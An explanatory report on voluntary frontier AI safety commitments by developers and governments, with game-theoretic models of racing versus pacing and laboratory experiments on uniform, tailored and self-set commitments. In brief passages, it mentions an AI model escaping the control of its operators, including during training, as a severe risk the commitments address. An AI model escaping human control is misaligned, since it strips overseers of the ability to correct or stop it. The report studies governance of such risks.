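# Voluntary AI safety commitments: how common and self-set targets affect the conduct of developers and governments

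## What voluntary safety commitments are and how they could change conduct

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law requires anyone to make or keep. Since 2023, companies and governments have made many such promises about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, have made promises that range from testing a model before release to stopping work on it. These promises address severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the people running it.

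In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the same set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks, to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

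Eight months earlier, the American developer Anthropic had made its own commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this policy, a model that passed a certain threshold of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, would trigger stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). No other company had a say in that threshold, and Anthropic could change it alone. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

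### Terms and types

A common target is a goal or rule that several parties adopt together. It is a uniform commitment if it requires the same of everyone. It is a tailored common commitment if the parties agree that each will do something different, for instance that the leading developer will slow down more than the others. A self-set target is a goal or threshold that a party chooses for itself and can change without anyone else's agreement.

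The Seoul text combines a common commitment with self-set targets. All sixteen companies promised to have thresholds, but each company chose its own. They agreed to take "input from trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate. The text does not require any two companies to set the same thresholds, so all sixteen could differ.

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. A developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a safety framework. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will first have safeguard Y in place". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls the same idea responsible capability scaling. Under this approach, a company sets its thresholds in advance, attaches specific measures to each, and prepares to pause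 if those measures are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found both conditions for halting development and clauses that let the developer update the policy later in the policies it compared.

Commitments also differ in what they specify. Some specify an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk. Others specify an action, such as a test or a delay, or a process for checking the developer's work.

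| What the promise fixes | One party sets it | Many parties set it together |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability | The promise of 27 nations to develop shared risk thresholds |
| An action | Anthropic's delay of its next training run | The Seoul companies' promise to attack their own models in search of faults |
| A process | Anthropic's permanent access for outside evaluators | The White House accord on auditors and internal controls |

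The joint outcome is the weakest of these commitments because it defines no threshold. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the 27 nations agreed to work out thresholds later. OpenAI has already defined one. In its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without human direction. More than two years after the 27 nations' agreement, ten companies and six countries signed a declaration hosted by the French president. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it still contained no shared risk limits, though the signatories did promise a common framework for evaluating models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

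Actions and processes are easier to verify. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and anyone with some knowledge of the company can check whether it does. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. But a company can game this target, meeting its measured wording while missing its purpose, by hiring an auditor and ignoring the findings.

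### Safety as a public good between two firms

Safety among rival AI developers is partly what economists call a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A serious accident at one company could turn the public and legislators against all the developers, so each gains from the others' caution.

Caution also costs companies money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the cost of testing and research, the lost revenue from products a company decides not to build, and the possible loss of the advantage of being first. Some of the benefit, however, goes to people who didn't buy the product. The paper gives the example of a possible brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars in 2018. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Companies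 may therefore spend less on safety than they would like the industry to spend.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Firms A and B each choose whether to take care or cut corners. Taking care costs a firm 3. Each firm that takes care also lowers the risk of an industry-wide scandal, and that reduction is worth 2 to both firms. If both take care, each receives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A does, A receives 2 − 3 = −1 and B receives 2. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

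| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it cuts corners, because it saves 3 and loses 2. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and end up with 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if both were cautious. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising restraint oneself. B does this in the top right cell, where it gets 2 from A's caution while cutting corners itself.

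Now suppose an accident would also ruin the firm that cut corners. If the firm is worth 20 and has a 10% chance of such an accident, its expected loss is 2, and it bears that loss alone.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A cuts corners | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Taking care is now the better choice whatever the other firm does, so neither firm needs a promise from its rival. This is true whenever the expected loss exceeds 1. At a 4% chance of ruin, the expected loss is only 0.8, and firms are again tempted to cut corners. Two firms with the same values but different estimates of the danger would therefore behave differently, which is one reason evidence about risk matters so much here.

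Promises have most to offer in an intermediate case. Suppose a firm that cuts corners alone loses customers and staff to its careful rival, which lowers its payoff by 2. If both firms cut corners, each loses only 0.5, because there is no careful rival to go to. Each firm then does best by copying the other. If its rival is careful, a firm gets 1 from care and 0 from cutting corners, and if its rival is careless, it gets −1 from care and −0.5 from cutting corners. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both firms could settle on care or both on carelessness, depending on what each expects of the other.

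Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which match numbers in the first table. Cooperation is easier when both firms benefit greatly from being careful (the 1), when a careful firm loses little if its rival cheats (the −1), when cheating gains little (the 2), and when both do badly if both are careless (the 0). The fifth condition is trust, which concerns what each firm expects the other to do. Askell and her co-authors also concede that being first may bring little or no advantage in AI, since later entrants can learn from the leader. In that case the pressure to cut corners would be weaker than the table suggests.

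OpenAI has described itself as the careful firm in the top right cell. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, it wrote that its pause in training that September came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards, so it had a reason to stress the competitive harm.

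### Routes from a promise to conduct

In soft coordination, parties adjust to one another through promises, expectations, reputation and review, without legal compulsion. A promise that nobody can enforce might still change what a developer does in several ways, not all of which depend on the same conditions.

In an assurance game, a promise can serve as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. If every developer expects the rest to stop at a particular capability, stopping there becomes the natural choice, but developers must be able to tell when they have reached it. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk, and reported in 2026 that this mostly had not happened. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was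 low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. OpenAI has since proposed replacing a description with a number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and would be used alongside other evaluations. Developers could converge on a number more easily than on a phrase, though it is unclear whether perplexity tracks danger closely enough.

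Conditional cooperation is the willingness to accept a burden if others accept it too. In that case, a promise gives a hesitant rival the assurance it is waiting for. Anthropic rewrote its policy along these lines in February 2026, separating the measures it would take regardless of others from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that a single company might find some safeguards impossible, and cited a RAND report's statement that the highest standard of protection against theft by states was "currently not possible". Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Seoul text has no equivalent. No signatory's duty depends on what the others do, and the signatories have not agreed how a company should respond if its rivals stop keeping their commitments.

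The same condition affects the choice between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding capability growth to the speed at which safety advances). Anthropic's chief executive argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on companies to improve their models more slowly.

Reputation can change how companies behave without any agreement between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice, and he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. He calls this a race to the top. Staff do appear to care, since 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement on pacing in July 2026 (listed in the references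 of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). But the recruitment story is one executive's recollection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name the practice whether or not it influenced them. He also objects that a company which races to the top while racing to build superintelligence encourages its rivals to do both.

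Customers can reward a safer product only if they can recognise one, and Askell and her co-authors doubt that most buyers of AI systems can.

Review could supply some of that information. The parties to a commitment can examine one another's records through peer review, and outside experts can do the same. A precise commitment gives reviewers a standard to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. Reviewers also need access, so Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, reported by Nolan (2026)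 in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, may matter more than another published document.

A promise can also change routines inside the company that makes it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the stricter safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Under such a rule, somebody has to produce an assessment before launch, and a team that wants to release its model has a reason to help build the safeguards. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This evidence is more concrete than the evidence for the other routes, but it is the company's own account, and nobody can observe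 what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Because the mechanism needs no cooperation from rivals, it can work with self-set targets as well as common ones.

Finally, developers may act because they expect legislation. Starting early may be cheaper than waiting until they are compelled, and a company's practice may shape the rules that follow. Anthropic points to legislation in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, under which governments have started to require published frameworks. Having a framework is then no longer voluntary, though the company still writes much of its content.

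### The view that promises are cheap talk

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that binds nobody and doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. In the first payoff table, a firm that plans to cut corners would still promise to take care, because it gains 2 if the promise persuades its rival to be careful. The rival knows this, so it ignores the promise. On this view, other firms can't learn from a signature whether the signer will take care.

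Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The White House accord has deadlines, but LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody yet knew what would happen to a company that missed them.

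The argument is weaker against promises that require a developer to give something up. A developer that delays a training run loses time whether or not others also delay, but the loss may be smaller than it looks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week delay, which offsets part of the lost time.

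A more serious objection is that promises delay regulation by giving governments something to point to instead of a law. When six companies signed the White House accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep to self-regulation. But the accord may not have displaced any law, since Anthropic had complained seven months earlier that safety legislation had little traction at the federal level. Several supporters of voluntary commitments also want legislation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text in remarks carried by Tech Monitor, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Amodei now argues that only a law can secure wide compliance, though a company can ask for the law it would find easiest to obey.

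### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make a first set of common safety pledges at the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley to testing before release.
- 21 May 2024: The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) announces the sixteen companies' common text.
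- May 2024: 27 nations agree at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds.
- 7 February 2025: The UK government adds further organisations to the list of Seoul signatories.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates its stricter safeguards for the first time.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces its policy with a rewritten version 3.0.
- July 2026: 1,386 employees of frontier companies sign a statement on pacing.
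- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it is rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI places a model, Astra, at its Critical cyber threshold for the first time.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
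- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, reported.
- 9 November 2026: Ten companies and six countries sign the Paris Call; Google, Meta, the United States and China do not.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces its training delay, and OpenAI calls for shared capability thresholds.
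- 3 December 2026: The White House and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors, internal controls and board reviews.
- Early December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sign the Dumfries House Principles in the United Kingdom, according to LaCasse.

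## Models of when rival developers hold back without a law

The effect of a promise to slow down depends partly on what rivals would do without it. The most detailed model of this problem is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote after the September 2026 call for pacing. It examines when two companies that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe speed without government intervention.

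### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability, A₁ or A₂, is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold X is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1, and neither firm can change it. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

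The danger depends only on the leading firm. Let D be the higher of the two capabilities minus X. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, is:

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in risk when capability passes the threshold, and φ(D) is additional risk that can grow with distance D, though never at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause, models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

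Before any disaster, firm i with rival j earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both firms develop at speed g, each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β), which equals α − β at full speed. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

The paper compares two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, two tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If tied slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If tied far above it, both race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses how far above the threshold to go before waiting.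 The pacing profile therefore leads to safety only from some starting points, because the leader never stops if safety is far enough behind.

### When pacing pays and when racing survives

Suppose both firms start level with the safety threshold. If they pace, there is no disaster and profits grow at g(α − β). Measured in multiples of the current profit rate, the value of pacing is:

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

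If they race, profits grow faster but may end. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, risk. The value of racing is then:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to:

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the risk that both firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If α − β = 0.2 and time is measured in years, the bound at g = 0.5 is 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year. At g = 0.8 it is 0.04, because firms give up less growth when safety moves quickly. Faster safety progress can also lower the effective hazard, since racing firms then pull ahead of safety more slowly, but the paper proves that the net effect never favours racing.

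This bound marks the point at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own. Racing remains an equilibrium beyond that point, because a firm that holds back loses more profit when its rival will race regardless. If a leader slows to g while its rival runs at full speed, the leader's profit grows at gα − β instead of α − β, so it gives up (1 − g)α. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

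Setting α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which keeps the difference at 0.2, gives these regions for the effective hazard:

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Both racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| g = 0.8 | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.10 | above 0.10 |

In the middle range of risk, the firms could end up either racing or pacing. This range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

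### Where a promise can matter

With g = 0.5, a discount rate of 0.3 and an effective hazard of 0.15, which lies in the middle region, pacing is worth five years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth four. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that is level with safety slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gets 0.3396, but would have got 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead follows the pacing profile, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

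As in the assurance game of the previous section, a promise could lead the firms to the better equilibrium by changing what each expects, even if no one enforces it. Each firm could also promise to pace as long as both have paced, and to race forever once either stops pacing. The paper proves that this threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. However, the firms in the model don't talk to each other, so the role of a promise is inferred from the existence of two equilibria.

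Executives have described preferences that fit the middle region. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," though this answer did not bind him to anything.

In the low-risk region, a promise to pace forever would fail. Both firms get more from racing together (R) than from pacing together (P), and a firm that races is guaranteed at least R whatever its rival does, because a slower rival increases its profits without adding to the danger. Free-riding is therefore not the obstacle, and better communication wouldn't help.

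"Low" here means low relative to the firms' profits. At g = 0.5, a disaster rate of 8% a year falls in the racing-only region. In a disaster, the firms in the model lose only their own future profits, but the public might lose far more and so want them to slow down much earlier. A law, liability or motives other than profit could close that gap. Askell and colleagues regard the assumption that companies care only about profit as a worst case and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

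The paper's strongest result for low risk is that racing is the only possible outcome, even when strategies depend on the whole history of play. This result also requires r + λ_eff to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 1.7 with the numbers above. That means firms would have to value a dollar of next year's profit at about 20 cents or less. More patient firms might reach some partial arrangement, but permanent pacing would still be impossible.

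Firms also do not always prefer pacing to other agreements. When the hazard is constant in the middle region and r + λ is below α, the paper's model has an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. One firm takes a turn at risky development, and the other gets its turn much later. This resembles a tailored common commitment, but the extra profit comes from accepting a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

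### Hidden capabilities and late discovery

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers have models that outsiders haven't seen, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the model, and the model creates neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

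In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is below a critical length. For a constant hazard above the threshold, and with the same α, β, r and g as before, the paper's formula gives:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4 years 7 months |
| 0.25 or more | any lag |

If racing can stay hidden for longer than the critical lag, each firm would gain by secretly racing, even though both would still prefer joint pacing. Secrecy thus turns a problem of expectations into one of free-riding, which a promise alone can't solve. Firms near the lower bound most need early disclosure, because they gain little from pacing and a short head start is enough to tempt them to race.

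*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's internal research. This gives a strategic reason for arrangements like Anthropic's permanent access for outside evaluators. Evaluators who report only to the company would not shorten the lag, however, because rivals need enough information to act on. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure can make pacing possible but can't ensure that firms choose it. The assumption that undeployed models create no risk is also doubtful, since a model could escape control during training.

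In *Racing to Ruin*, the two economists' earlier model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Firms can go too far even when each sees immediately that the other has stopped. With the profit formula used above, both would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β (0.2 in the example), but in every equilibrium at least one firm continues until the hazard reaches α (0.5). A firm that has stopped cannot restart, so it cannot punish a rival that carries on. In the later model, firms can resume development, and the prospect of renewed racing helps to hold them back. A pause that either side can end may therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent stop.

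If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, one equilibrium is that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. If they learn sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a reckless type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. A promise could lead firms to stop at intermediate trust, but it would achieve little at low trust, because a reckless firm could make it too. More transparency can do harm at first. If firms detect a stop somewhat faster, they lose less by waiting for the rival to stop first, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both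 stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still.

### A race with one winner

In an older model, knowing more about rivals makes everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity.

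Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting precaution by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The same cut costs ε/n, the added risk multiplied by the team's existing chance of winning. The two balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. For μ = 1.5, the formulas for the three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster:

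| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Information is harmful here because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. The teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information instead lets a firm respond to its rival's conduct, and the expected response deters cheating. A commitment to share results could therefore encourage corner-cutting if it reveals that a rival is about to catch up, or support restraint if it proves that a rival has kept to an agreed speed.

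In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, but they don't model how teams would make or keep one.

### Races in which firms copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Two players race through a number of development steps towards a large prize. A safe player gives up some payoff at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids this loss and moves faster, at a speed s above 1, but loses everything with probability p if it is unsafe throughout.

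When the race is short, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If the prize is worth 1 per step to a safe player who wins alone, two safe players who share it get 0.5 each. An unsafe player beats a safe one and expects (1 − p)s, while the safe player gets almost nothing. Two unsafe players expect (1 − p)s/2 each. Two players therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because safe players must also do well enough when they keep meeting unsafe ones.

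For s = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Players get higher payoffs by taking risks below 0.33, and safe development spreads by itself above 0.78. The paper calls the range in between the dilemma zone, where safe development would give everyone a higher payoff but unsafe development takes over.

Players in this zone face one of two problems, depending on p. At p = 0.5, an unsafe player facing a safe one expects 0.75, more than the 0.5 from joint safety, so it would break a promise even if it trusted its rival. At p = 0.7, it expects only 0.45, so safety is the best reply to safety, and a believable promise might be enough. The change happens at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67.

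Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't shift the boundaries between zones in a short race, because the player has already lost the prize by the time it responds. Adding more teams widens the dilemma zone and eliminates the zone in which safety spreads by itself, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who cuts corners. In long races, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, safe strategies do much better. Han and colleagues even find cases where players are more careful than would maximise their combined payoff.

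*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studthe same game on networks. Little changed when every player had the same number of connections, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few players had many and most had few. This suggests that influencing a small number of central companies could change the conduct of many others. But the simulations had at least 100 players imitating one another, and it is unclear how closely this resembles bargaining among a handful of frontier developers.

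### Promises with sanctions for breach

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety agreement to the race. Before the race starts, two players can promise to develop safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. Either may refuse without penalty, but if a player accepts and then develops unsafely, the other player or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down.

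The players can follow five strategies when they do the punishing themselves:

- commit, act safely with a committed partner, and punish a partner who cheats;
- commit and act safely with a committed partner, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and cheat;
- refuse to commit and act unsafely;
- refuse to commit but act safely anyway.

Under both honest committing strategies, a player acts unsafely if its partner refuses to commit, so the partner cannot exploit the player's restraint.

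At low risk, the most common strategy becomes openly refusing to commit and developing unsafely. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who commit and punish cheats are the most common. At higher risk, most players develop safely without any commitment. In the dilemma zone, there is generally less unsafe behaviour when players have the option to commit than with punishment alone, and an outside institution achieves similar results.

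The effect of a sanction depends heavily on how much it slows the punisher. In one case, the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce the cheat's speed by 1. In another, it gives up 1, the whole speed of a safe player, and players who commit and then cheat can survive in the population. Han and colleagues propose damage to a company's public reputation as one possible penalty, but their model doesn't establish that this would slow a real company enough to deter cheating.

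The claim about over-regulation also depends on whose welfare is counted. When the risk of an accident is low, punishing all unsafe development reduces the developers' average payoff, while punishing only broken promises leaves them free to take risks. But that average excludes people outside the race. If an accident would harm them, some of the risk-taking that the model treats as beneficial would be a loss to society.

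Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, studied a more general game in which somebody has to pay to set up the agreement. Defectors took over when compensation for a breach was too low. Even honest participants could free-ride by accepting agreements that others had paid to arrange. In one-off games where the proposer paid before knowing whether anyone would accept, proposers needed these free-riders to keep defectors out. In repeated games, the free-riders generally reduced cooperation. When players could also apologise for a breach and be forgiven, exploiters took over if apologising reduced their payoff only a little.

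### How far the assumptions carry

The models disagree partly because they describe different races.

| Model | Number of players | Who loses in a disaster | What a player can observe | What determines safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two | Both | Rival's capability, at once or after a lag | A threshold rising at fixed speed, and the leader's distance from it |
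| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model | Two | Both | Rival's stop, at once or after a delay | When the last firm stops |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Everyone | No capability, its own, or all | The winner's precautions |
| Han and colleagues, race model | Pairs, with larger groups in an extension | The unsafe player, or everyone in an extension | Rival's previous move | Each player's choice at each step |
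| Han and colleagues, commitment model | Pairs | The unsafe player | Whether the rival committed, and any breach | Each player's choice, with sanctions |

The pacing result depends on the disaster being shared, because a firm can gain from slowing down only if its rival also wants to avoid the disaster and responds. In the short races modeled by Han and colleagues, sharing the damage among the participants did not change the results, because the final prize still dominated the payoffs.

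The assumption that safety advances by itself is more restrictive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm cannot hire more safety researchers or build better safeguards, so the model cannot be used to evaluate most of what companies promised at Seoul. A slowdown that freed staff for safety work would raise g and make pacing easier to sustain, but it might have the opposite effect if researchers needed the newest models to make progress on safety.

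Two firms are also easier to coordinate than six or sixteen. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that perfectly observed firms eventually stop extends to more than two firms, but the pacing results cover only two. A newcomer that had signed nothing could race while the others paced. The results from Armstrong and colleagues, and those from Han and colleagues on short races, also depend on the race ending with a final prize. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

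These models assume that all players know the odds, but real developers disagree about them. At g = 0.5, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.05 would rather race, even if it fully trusted a rival with an estimate of 0.15 to hold back. Nobody has measured α, β or the effective hazard for actual companies, so the models cannot show which region the industry is in. They also cannot predict which equilibrium firms in the middle region would reach, because that depends on expectations that the payoffs alone do not determine.

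## Experiments comparing uniform, tailored and individual commitments

Economists have used laboratory experiments to compare the forms an agreement can take. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) ran the closest test of common against self-set targets in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. They recruited 500 people in Munich in 2018 and paid them an average of about €20, depending on their decisions. The question came from climate policy, but participants read only about investing in a "group project".

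### Four unequal parties and three designs

In the main experiment, each group had four members who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project.

| Party | Starting money | Return from each unit that anyone invests | Most it could invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 100 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 80 |

Each unit invested costs the investor 1 and produces 2.2 for the group as a whole. Members get back less than 1 from each unit they invest, so a selfish member would invest nothing. The group earns the most when its members invest 300 in total.

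Before investing, each member decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals under one of three designs:

- **Individual:** each participant commits only itself, to whatever amount it likes. This is a self-set target.
- **Tailored:** each participant proposes an amount for every participant, and a commitment exists only if all of them accept the same list.
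- **Uniform:** each participant proposes one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applies to all participants.

Each person saw only one design and played five rounds, each with new anonymous partners, so nobody could build a reputation. The software enforced commitments in some sessions, while in others people could break them without penalty.

### How a common minimum changes the incentive

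Suppose each unit costs 1 and returns 0.4 to every party. A party that commits alone to one more unit loses 0.6. If a minimum that binds all four parties rises by one unit, each party pays 1, receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and gains 0.6. With three participants, each still gains 0.2. With only two, each receives 0.8 and loses 0.2, so both would rather keep the minimum at zero. In the experiment, this problem affected any pair that included A or B. C and D had higher returns and would have gained from a minimum that bound just the two of them.

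The uniform design also protects participants that make high proposals. A high proposal takes effect only if nobody proposes less, so no participant has to invest more than the minimum it proposed. Each can therefore propose the level it would like everyone to adopt. If all four take part, that level is 85 for A and B and 75 for C and D. The lowest proposal is then 75, which gives a total of 300, the best outcome for the group.

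A tailored negotiation has no such obvious answer, because many lists of commitments would benefit every party, and each party prefers those in which the others invest more. Party A gains from any deal that requires it to invest less than two-thirds of what the others invest together, and C gains from any that requires it to invest less than four times what the others invest.

The weakness of the uniform design is that parties are tempted to stay out. If all four parties invest 75, a party with a return of 0.4 gains 0.4 × 300 − 75 = 45. If it stays out and invests nothing while the other three still invest 75 each, it gains 0.4 × 225 = 90. Free-riding on the agreement itself becomes more attractive as the agreement becomes more ambitious.

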